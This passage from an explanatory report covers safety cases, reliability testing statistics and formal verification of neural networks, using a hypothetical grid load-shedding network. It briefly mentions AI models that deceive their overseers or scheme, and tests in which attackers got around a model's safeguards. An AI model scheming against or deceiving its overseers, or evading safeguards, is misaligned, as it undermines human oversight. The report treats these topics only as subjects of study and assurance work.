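| The data represent this grid | A count of examples for each combination of conditions | The simulator that produced them models old generators badly |
| The network meets its requirements on new disturbances | Results on the hidden verification data | A developer had seen some of the cases |
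| The network still works after installation | Six months of shadow deployment | No severe disturbance occurred in those months |

The argument is the explanation of why each piece of evidence supports its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety framework for leaving this out. The framework goes straight from the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack to some evidence.

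*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test in which the frequency fell to 48.2 Hz. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim. The bad simulator is an undercutting defeater because it means the company's tests are no longer evidence that the network will perform well on the real grid, though it still might.

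*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes an approach in which an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported. The company must either refute the doubt or openly accept that it remains. It can fix the list of losses and investigate who saw the hidden data, but it cannot arrange a severe disturbance for the shadow trial, so it would have to accept that doubt and probably keep the relays as a backup.

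### When the model is general-purpose

Suppose the company also wants a language model that reads alarms and operating procedures and suggests what staff should do during a disturbance. The company did not train the model and cannot see most of the training data, so it cannot obtain much of the AMLAS evidence. It also cannot list every possible input, because staff may ask anything. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version, and the company's test results would then be for a version it no longer uses.

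Habli and colleagues designed their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument to cover both this model and the load-shedding network. The top level is an ethical argument, which includes who benefits from a system and who bears its risks. This matters for load shedding because a network that minimises the number of customers it disconnects might cut off the same thinly populated district every time. Below it, a system argument covers the equipment, staff and setting, and has to show that the system stays safe both within and outside its intended operating conditions. Each AI model then has its own argument, which follows AMLAS if the model has a single purpose. The argument for a general-purpose model has to show that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, either because the model cannot cause them or because controls reduce the risk.

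Dividing the case in this way also divides the work, since the developer is best placed to argue about the model's capabilities and the operator about its own control room. But the developer's argument may not cover what the operator needs to know. Developers' safety cases have concentrated on catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and on models that deceive their overseers. Habli and colleagues cite British and American government tests of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found that attackers could get around its safeguards and obtain help with harmful requests. That finding is useful, but it gives the operator almost no evidence about whether the model will misread an alarm.

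The BIG argument provides a structure that has not yet been demonstrated in full. It illustrates each part with a different system, including a dressing robot, a drone and a hospital ward, and no example follows a single product through the whole argument. Habli and colleagues ask for case studies of real AI systems.

Safety-case research in 2026 has largely examined what developers publish. Feakins and colleagues, one of whom is also an author of both AMLAS and the BIG argument, think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but follow little of the practice. They argue that a typical case defends releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it, and hardly covers the decisions made in training. They also acknowledge that not all conventional methods will transfer. Many quantitative techniques may work poorly on such unpredictable models, and developers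 have no settled industry standards from which to derive safety requirements.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one such case, in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. The outside reviewers divided the argument into branches, checked every step and criticised one another's findings. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing justifications and unresolved defeaters. Outsiders could find these gaps in a leading developer's argument once they had the text, though the gaps do not show that the model could scheme.

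Outsiders often have little to work with when they check a safety claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists what they would need to check different kinds of claim. For one kind, the list includes the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training, and the software that ran the evaluation. Developers almost never release either.

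The company can still make some claims without the developer's help. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. Constrained claims are more promising for an operator. For example, the company's own engineers can check that the model can display suggestions but has no connection to the breakers, and this stays true when the supplier changes the model. But this claim does not cover bad advice, so the company would still have to retest the advice after each model change, and would need a contract that obliges the supplier to announce changes.

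### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they may collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case and was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that those who prepared the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the work as paperwork. Habli and colleagues accept that a safety case can degenerate in this way when an organisation adopts the document without the attitude that should go with it.

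There is some evidence that weak reasoning extends beyond the Nimrod safety case. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and judged the frequency of logical fallacies in them to be significant, though three cases are too few to give a rate for the field. Critics also say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Habli and colleagues, who have spent years developing safety cases, concede that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible, without proof of their value.

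*Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls competent external reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias but notes that they tend to arrive near the end, when changes are expensive. It therefore recommends that the people writing the case search for defeaters throughout the work and record them in the case. They can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. At the transmission company, an engineer with no stake in the project might spend a month trying to show that the network will black out the grid.

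Published safety arguments often don't follow this advice. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers for safety arguments and often found partial ones that mentioned no defeaters. Its final set contained six arguments from ten papers, including some by its own team.

A list of defeaters can also make a safety case look stronger than it is. Suppose the company scores its case by the share of doubts it has resolved, and has resolved eight out of ten, leaving two serious ones open. If it adds twenty trivial doubts and answers them all, the score rises to 28 out of 30, but the grid is no safer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a standard record for each doubt, with the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do. A reviewer can then look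 for the serious doubts that are still open.

Other methods try to calculate confidence in the whole argument. An analyst estimates how likely each low-level claim is to be true, and a formula combines the estimates. The result depends heavily on how the claims are connected. If the four claims in the table each have a 95% chance of being true, and they fail independently, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. If they can only be false together, because of one shared mistake, the chance is 95%. The analyst has to choose between these assumptions, often without data.

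*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes an attempt by two other researchers to reproduce the published examples of such methods. The attempt had little success, and some of the results were implausible. Diemert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who work on real safety cases. Most relied on review by colleagues, defeaters and checklists, and they were wary of numerical scores. Diemert and colleagues recruited the interviewees from their own professional contacts, so the study describes what some experienced people do but doesn't show that it works.

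All these replies assume that a competent assessor can tell a good argument from a bad one. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewers may have to find the argument and evidence among many documents, and that authors tend to assume the reviewer knows the system as well as they do. But there seems to be no published measurement of how often assessors reach the same verdict on the same case, or how often they reach the right one.

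*Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014) proposed experiments to test the hypothesis that aviation regulators lack the knowledge to compare the strength of two arguments, or to judge a safety argument that does not rest on existing standards. It expected them to be good at judging whether a system complies with those standards. The paper predicted that very few regulators would agree to take part. It would also be hard to write test arguments for which everyone accepts that there is a right answer. An assessor of the load-shedding network would have to judge an argument that does not rest on existing standards, because those standards do not settle what evidence is enough for a neural network.

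## How much testing a reliability claim needs

AMLAS does not specify how many tests the company's network must pass. If the company wants to claim a particular failure rate, a short statistical calculation gives the minimum number. Running tests that satisfy the calculation's assumptions is much harder.

### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose the network's pfd is p, and each test is an independent demand drawn from the conditions the network will meet in use. The network passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants n to be so large that a network with a pfd of p or worse would rarely pass them all. If such a network would get through at most 5% of the time, the company has 95% confidence. For any confidence C, it needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − C, which gives

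n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

If a function runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). The same reasoning then gives

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, both formulas come to about three divided by the failure rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To show that a function fails less than once in a billion hours, the company would have to run it for about 3 billion hours (342,000 years) without a failure.

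If the company wants to allow one failure, it needs more tests, because a bad network could also fail only once and pass.

| Pfd to be shown, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Before testing begins, the company has to decide how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4,742. A network with a pfd of 0.001 would then have two chances to pass, which raises the probability that the company accepts it from 5% to about 7.6%.

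Requiring a perfect run also rejects many good networks. A network with a pfd of 0.0005, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends limiting the chance of rejecting a good system as well as the chance of accepting a bad one. To keep both chances at 5% in this case, the company would need about 31,000 tests and could allow up to 22 failures.

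### Testing the load-shedding network

The load-shedding function has to meet SIL 2, so its probability of failure on demand (pfd) must be below 0.01. If real emergencies come once a year, collecting the 299 needed to show this would take 299 years. Suppose the company also counts smaller disturbances, in which the network only has to decide whether to act, bringing the total to 20 demands a year. Most of the evidence would then come from these easy cases, and showing a pfd of 0.001, the strict end of SIL 2, would still take about 3,000 demands, or 150 years.

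The evidence therefore has to come mainly from simulation, which suits load shedding better than many other jobs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that test time depends on how often a system receives an input and how quickly testers can run each test. They take a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and a test lasting a tenth of a second. A system with ten inputs a second, such as a flight control computer, would need 1.14 million years of testing, but one with a single input a day would need only 1.32 years. They warn that tests of slow systems usually take longer to run, and that someone also has to work out whether each answer was right. Even so, if one simulated disturbance takes a minute of computing, the company can run 2,995 in about 50 hours.

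The company then has to show that the simulator's pass/fail results are correct. It can replay recorded disturbances from its own grid and compare the simulated frequency with the real one, second by second. The comparison should include complications such as old generators that disconnect early and measurements that arrive late. If the simulator reports half of the network's failures as successes, 2,995 clean tests support a pfd of only 0.002, and running more tests on the same simulator does not correct this error.

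The mix of test scenarios also has to match real use. Reliability engineers call the demands a system will meet, and how often each occurs, its operational profile. Suppose the network fails in one in 20 storm disturbances but only one in 10,000 other disturbances. If storms make up 1% of the tests, its pfd appears to be 0.0006, which is below 0.001. But if storms cause 10% of the real disturbances on this grid, its true pfd is 0.005.

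The company's existing tests will probably have the wrong mix of cases for estimating reliability, because the hidden verification data, which testers collect to break the network, will contain far more strange cases than a normal year does. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes this kind of testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. Both are useful, but a count of faults can be a poor guide to reliability. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

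The company has to estimate part of the operational profile by judgement, because it has few records of severe storms and the future grid will have different power stations. It can at least try several plausible mixes of operating conditions and report the worst result.

### Correlated tests and changing conditions

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Simulated disturbances often are not, because engineers tend to create them by slightly varying a few hundred recorded events. If the company makes ten versions of each of 300 events, and the network always handles all ten versions of an event in the same way, the company has only 300 independent tests, not 3,000. A run with no failures then supports a pfd of about 0.01 rather than 0.001. Real correlations are usually weaker, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*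 (2022) warns that ignoring even slight ones can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

The formula also assumes that p stays constant. A frozen neural network's pfd depends on the inputs it receives, so distribution shift can raise the pfd even though the software has not changed. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats a learned component's failure probability as constant only while its input distribution is expected to be stable. That period may be short for a transmission company that connects new solar farms every month.

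A recent experiment with vehicle sensors shows how much these two assumptions can matter. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied neural networks that find cars in laser scans. The system rejects detections that are too uncertain, and the target was that, on average, no more than 1% of the accepted detections in each scan would be wrong. They chose the uncertainty cut-off under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether the system still met the target under another, such as rain.

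One of Patel and Jung's two data sets contains 6,019 scans, but they come from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each, and successive scans show the same cars on the same road. The formula requires 299 samples to choose a cut-off and 368 to test it (more because they used a stricter confidence level for the test), so the data set is large enough only if every scan counts as independent. On that assumption, 168 of their 240 comparisons were conclusive, but only five were when they counted recordings instead, and all five concerned a much looser limit of 10%. Neither data set was large enough to show that the system met the 1% target under any condition.

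The scan-by-scan results still suggest that a change of conditions can raise the error rate. With a cut-off chosen to meet the 10% limit, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty scores separate right detections from wrong ones did not fall, so an engineer watching only that measure would have missed the problem. Where a cut-off carried over to new conditions did meet the 1% target, it did so by rejecting at least 71% of the correct detections, which would leave the system of little use to a driver.

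The results come from one type of detector and are not evidence about grids. But the company could make the same mistake by treating every second of a recorded disturbance as a separate test.

### What an update does to the evidence

Test results describe the version that was tested. When a programmer changes one module of a conventional program, an assessor can sometimes argue that the rest behaves as before, but nobody has a general way to show this for a retrained network. *SoK* (2026), a review of failures in product security evaluation, finds that learned components fit badly with certification because changing the weights creates a new version.

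Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the software. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. If the load-shedding network fails one of its 2,995 tests and the supplier retrains it, the company has to restart its count of failure-free tests from zero.

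Suppose the supplier releases a new version every six months. At 20 disturbances a year, each version handles about ten before it is replaced. Ten successes in a row show, at 95% confidence, only that the pfd is below 0.26, which does not reach even SIL 1, so real operation will never produce enough evidence about any single version.

Simulation can keep up, since 50 hours of computing fits easily into six months. The company should draw new disturbances each time, because the supplier may have trained the new version on the old test cases. It also needs people to check the results and decide whether the simulator still matches the grid. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full acceptance campaigns, with a list of changes that would trigger a new campaign. The company could also refuse most updates, and it should probably insist on that right in the contract.

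### The limit that testing cannot pass

In civil aviation, the best-known requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini think this is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. In separate 1993 papers, they and Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can show by testing that software meets this requirement.

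Even if testers ran 10,000 copies of a system that exactly met Butler and Finelli's target, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli then examine two ways to shorten the testing. Developers can plot how a program's reliability improves as they remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. The versions' small failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, they failed together far more often than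 independence would predict. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as proving that a single version is reliable enough.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different argument. If software has run for t hours without failing, and an assessor knows nothing else about it, they calculate an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only modest claims about the next thousand. They find that other evidence, including the developer's record and mathematical proof, adds some confidence, but not several orders of magnitude even when combined. They attribute the problem to a lack of evidence, which better statistics cannot fix. They accept that extremely reliable software exists. American telephone switches had met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people knew this only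 because so many switches had run for so long.

They advise designing the surrounding system so that no software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time already took this approach by barring anyone from assuming a probability of failure on demand below 0.0001 for safety-critical software.

The argument applies to neural networks as well as ordinary code because it treats the software as a black box. The transmission company could still make the claim it wants, since a pfd of 0.01 or 0.001 takes a feasible number of simulated tests. Stronger claims become hard to support sooner than the formula suggests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. For a pfd of 0.0001, the company could run 30,000 simulated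 disturbances in three weeks. But the simulator would also have to be wrong in fewer than about one in 10,000 tests, and the company has only 20 real disturbances a year to check it against.

### Adding prior evidence

One reply to the 1993 papers is that an assessor usually knows something else about the software. Bayesian statistics lets the assessor express that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the pfd, and then update it with test results. But nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible value. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) develops a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports, then calculates the most pessimistic prior that agrees with them.

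Suppose that after studying the load-shedding network's design and history, the assessor is 80% sure that its pfd is 0.0001 or lower, and has no view about the other 20%. The company wants 95% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 0.001. In the worst case, the 80% sits at exactly 0.0001. The 20% sits just above 0.001, where the network is bad enough to break the claim but good enough to pass many tests. After k tests without a failure, the confidence is

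0.8 × 0.9999ᵏ / (0.8 × 0.9999ᵏ + 0.2 × 0.999ᵏ)

This reaches 95% after 1,731 tests, compared with 2,995 from the simple formula. If the assessor had begun 90% sure, 830 tests would have been enough. An assessor who began only 50% sure would need 3,270, which is more than the simple formula requires. (The two methods answer slightly different questions. The simple formula limits how often a bad network would pass, while the Bayesian one gives the probability that this network is good.)

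So the saving depends on whether the assessor can justify the 80%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its record. If the method has succeeded in all of n similar projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes out of three give exactly 80%. But success here means a pfd of 0.0001 or lower, and showing that would take about 30,000 tests without a failure for each of the three earlier networks. Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that software projects are ever similar enough for the calculation to hold. A supplier with many customers might build such a record over time if it shared the results.

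When a system is updated, the old version's record is the natural prior for the new version's reliability. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues) presents a conservative Bayesian method for software that people believe is better than what it replaces. The company would still need a reason to believe that a retrained network is better, and a higher average score is a weak reason.

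Salako and Muhammad add that the method is cautious only about the claim being assessed. The most pessimistic prior for "the pfd is below 0.001" differs from the one for "the network will handle the next 20 disturbances", so an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim. The simplest versions also assume independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from that assumption can change the answer significantly.

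### Testing the rare cases more often

Another response is to concentrate tests where failures are most likely. In importance sampling, testers run dangerous cases more often than they occur in operation, then give those results less weight to compensate. Zhao notes that this produces an unbiased estimate of the real failure probability under the stated sampling assumptions.

The saving can be very large. Suppose the company knew that the network could fail only when two lines fail together, and that this happens in 1% of disturbances. To show an overall pfd below 0.001, it would only need to show a pfd below 0.1 in those cases, which takes 29 tests without a failure. But without an independent argument that the network is safe in the other 99% of disturbances, the company would have to test those too and would lose most of the saving.

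Engineers know that steel beams tend to fail under high loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no such dependable measure of stress, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of events nobody had thought of. The same is true of learned components. According to *SoK*, testers discover their typical failures and cannot specify them in advance. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) offers a partial solution for conventional programs. Its method calculates the exact failure probability for the parts of a program that are simple enough to analyse and uses random tests for the rest. The method depends on following the paths through the code, which reveal little about a neural network.

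### Introducing the network in stages

The company can also give the network a small role at first and expand it as evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers in other fields build trust by making small improvements to a proven design and leaving each one in service long enough to gather a convincing record. They doubt this works as well for software. In some large systems, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

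At the transmission company, the record would also grow too slowly. One year at the advice stage without a failure shows only that the pfd is below about 0.14. Five years without a failure would lower this bound to 0.03, if the supplier released no updates and the grid did not change. Staged introduction limits the harm an undiscovered fault can do, but it cannot by itself support a claim of SIL 2.

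The live disturbances are more useful as a check on the simulator, because the company can compare each prediction with what the grid did. If the simulator predicted that the frequency would stop falling at 49.2 Hz and it actually fell to 48.9 Hz, that one disturbance gives the company reason to doubt thousands of simulated results.

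## What mathematical verification can prove about a neural network

Concentrating tests on the dangerous cases saves most of the work only if the company has another reason to trust its network in the remaining 99% of cases. A mathematical proof could provide one, because it covers every set of readings within stated limits, whereas a test shows only how the network responds to one set.

An engineer gives a verification tool the trained network, a region of inputs (usually a range for each measurement) and a property the output should have. The tool then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region, or to find a counterexample, an input that violates the property. The proof does not depend on how often each input occurs, so the engineer does not need to estimate the operational profile.

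### Working out the bounds by hand

For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, the supply shortfall in gigawatts (GW), and one output, y, the amount of demand to disconnect. Its two hidden neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − 1)

y = a − b

Suppose the company wants to prove that for any shortfall between 0 and 2 GW, the network never disconnects more than 1.2 GW. Bound propagation starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates the range of possible values at each step through the network. Since x lies between 0 and 2, so does a. The value of x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1. These ranges allow y to be as large as 2 − 0 = 2 and as small as 0 − 1 = −1.

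An upper bound of 2 neither proves nor disproves the property. For y to reach 2, a would have to be 2 while b was 0, but a is 2 only when x is 2, and then b is 1. The calculation treated the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same x.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases. When x is at most 1, b is zero and y equals x, so y is at most 1. When x is between 1 and 2, b equals x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The network disconnects at most 1 GW in both cases, which proves the property.

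The first calculation is an incomplete method. If its bounds satisfy the property, the property holds, but otherwise the result is "unknown". Given enough time, a complete method reaches a definite answer for any ReLU network, because it can keep splitting the problem into cases until each neuron is fixed as on or off. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

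Better bounds avoid most of this splitting. In the example, b is never less than x − 1, so y is never more than x − (x − 1) = 1, which answers the question without splitting into cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools now combine such bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

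No tool is likely to be fast on every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables. For each network, a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a tool that verified every network quickly would also solve all such puzzles quickly. The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case, and networks trained for real jobs are often easier to verify.

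### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tried their tool, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had replaced its original 2 GB table of advice with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five measurements, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those could not rule out a bad response between the tested points.

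| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If it is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
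| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Stopped at the time limit |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is far away and slow, failed in 35 of the 36 networks checked. The networks broke it because they strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. Katz and colleagues say this behavior turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the requirement.

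The 2017 experiments also showed that robustness is harder to prove over a larger region of inputs. A network is locally robust if small changes to one particular input do not change its advice. Reluplex could prove this for the ACAS Xu networks, sometimes in a few seconds. A network is globally robust if this holds for every input, and Reluplex could prove that only for small networks. The transmission company could probably obtain local proofs around each of its few hundred recorded disturbances, but those proofs would not cover a storm that resembled none of them.

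### What the tools can handle now

Researchers compare their tools in VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020 and held its seventh edition in Lisbon in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the 2025 edition, three of the seven tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. Part of the improvement over earlier results comes from faster computers. The technique is also available in ordinary engineering software. MathWorks gives its customers the ACAS Xu proofs as a worked example in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

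The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95%. That figure makes the field look more capable than it is, because 1,080 of the questions concerned two very small networks. The table shows the winner's results on selected benchmarks from the main track and an extended track. Size is the number of parameters, the values a network learns during training.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Questions settled |
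|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 20 seconds each | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds each | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds each | 125 of 200 |
| Power-system optimisation | 4,000 to 680,000 | 6 hours in total | 63 of 69 |
| Image recognition, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds each | 129 of 200 |
| Image recognition, VGG-16 | 138 million | 6 hours in total | 18 of 18 |

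The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has a perfect score, but some of its questions allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are more than a thousand times smaller, yet the tool settled fewer than two-thirds of the questions about them. The people who set the transformer and CIFAR-100 questions removed those that a simpler method could answer, so the scores on these questions understate what the tool could do on an unfiltered set.

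Other choices make the results look better than they would be on a working product. The competition's two transformers, the type of network behind large language models, have only two or three layers because their designers made them small enough to verify. They label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A company that wants a network it can verify may have to accept a less accurate one.

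Large language models are far beyond this range. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of VGG-16 and nearly a million times the size of the vision transformers. Even with a much faster tool, someone would have to state the property mathematically. That is simple for "never order more than 1.2 GW", which is a condition on one number, but nobody has a formula for "never give a control room misleading advice".

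The sentence-sorting benchmark shows how much of a language system can currently be verified. One of its two networks detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other sorts medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tool verifies only the small network that sorts those numbers, not the language model. It checks a box of values around each sentence and its paraphrases, and it found a counterexample in 60% of the boxes. Some of those counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

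### Proofs for power systems

Power engineers took up these methods soon after the aircraft work. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed was the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems. Their networks classify the state of a grid as safe or unsafe. The safety criteria included whether the grid would survive the loss of any single component and whether small oscillations would die out.

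Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis translated each network into a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear equations in which some variables can take only whole values. Each ReLU neuron has a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and a standard solver searches the combinations. The method can find the whole range of inputs that a network will classify as safe, and nearby inputs for which its classification changes. They demonstrated it on standard test grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect.

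In a power grid, the inputs depend on one another. If a verification tool can choose any value within each measurement's range, it may report a counterexample that is physically impossible, such as high flow on every line with almost no demand. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) therefore adds the grid's equations to the problem in a form that modern verification tools accept.

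The power-system benchmark in VNN-COMP deals with constraint violations. Grid operators regularly solve an optimisation problem to decide how much each generator should produce. A neural network can predict the solution quickly, but its prediction may break a physical limit. The benchmark checks four kinds of limit:

- the power flowing into each bus matches the power flowing out;
- no line carries more than its rated power;
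- every generator stays within its capacity;
- voltages stay within their permitted range.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the 69 properties, found counterexamples to five and left six undecided. Each proof shows that if demand changes a little from a known workable pattern, the worst violation stays below a threshold, which may still allow some violation. The benchmark's designers set the thresholds and the size of the demand changes by checking that a simple search could not easily find a counterexample, rather than by working out what a real grid can tolerate. They also say that the changes do not exactly match physical laws. The benchmark is good evidence that the tools can handle power-system neural networks with up to 402 inputs, but it does not show that any grid would be safe.

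The company's load-shedding network may well be small enough for these tools. Its engineers might prove that the network always disconnects at least 200 MW when the frequency is below 48.8 Hz and falling, or that losing one sensor never changes the amount it disconnects by more than 10%. Such proofs do not give a pfd, but they rule out particular kinds of failure, so testers can concentrate on the others. They are also easier to replace than an operating record when the network is updated. A proof applies only to the weights it was made for, but if the supplier retrains the network, the company can rerun the tool overnight.

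### How a proved system can still fail

A proof can be correct but establish the wrong property. The tiny network provably never disconnects more than 1.2 GW, but if the shortfall is 2 GW, it disconnects 1 GW and leaves the grid 1 GW short. If an engineer had asked whether the network always covers the shortfall, the verification tool would have returned a counterexample, such as a shortfall of 1.5 GW. Verification tools only check the stated requirement, so people who know the grid still have to validate that it is the right one.

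The main safety claim, that the frequency will stay above 48.5 Hz, also depends on how the grid responds after the breakers open. Proving it is much harder than proving a limit on the neural network's output, because engineers need equations for the grid as well as the network. The 2025 competition included a set of control tasks that combine a network with the system it controls, and the winner settled all 12 questions. But those systems have between two and six state variables, while a national grid has thousands.

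Another competition benchmark concerned the stability of a small drone, and α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the rest. The benchmark represents the drone's motion with a second neural network, trained to approximate the real equations. If that approximation is poor, a valid proof may not apply to the real drone. The company would face the same problem if its grid model left out the tendency of its old generators to disconnect early.

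Events can also fall outside the region. If the company proved its property for shortfalls of up to 2 GW and then loses 2.5 GW, the proof does not apply. A runtime monitor could detect this and hand control to conventional relays. A faulty sensor whose readings stay within the normal range would be harder to notice, because the proof would hold for the reading and not for the actual state of the grid.

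Rounding can also affect whether a proof holds, because different processors round calculations differently. In 2025 the organisers found, for the first time, counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. The differences were tiny, and a property that holds with a comfortable margin should still hold despite them. But a property proved with no margin on a supplier's server might not hold on the processor inside the protection equipment.

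The verification tool may itself be wrong. One 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 properties that its designers had made false, with counterexamples that were hard to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second in the competition, wrongly marked 12 of the properties as proved, and another tool, CORA, wrongly marked 18. The company could run two tools built by separate teams, although they might share a mistake. A better safeguard is for the tool to output its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Kaulen and colleagues make that a long-term goal for the competition, so buyers cannot yet assume that a tool will do it.

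### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

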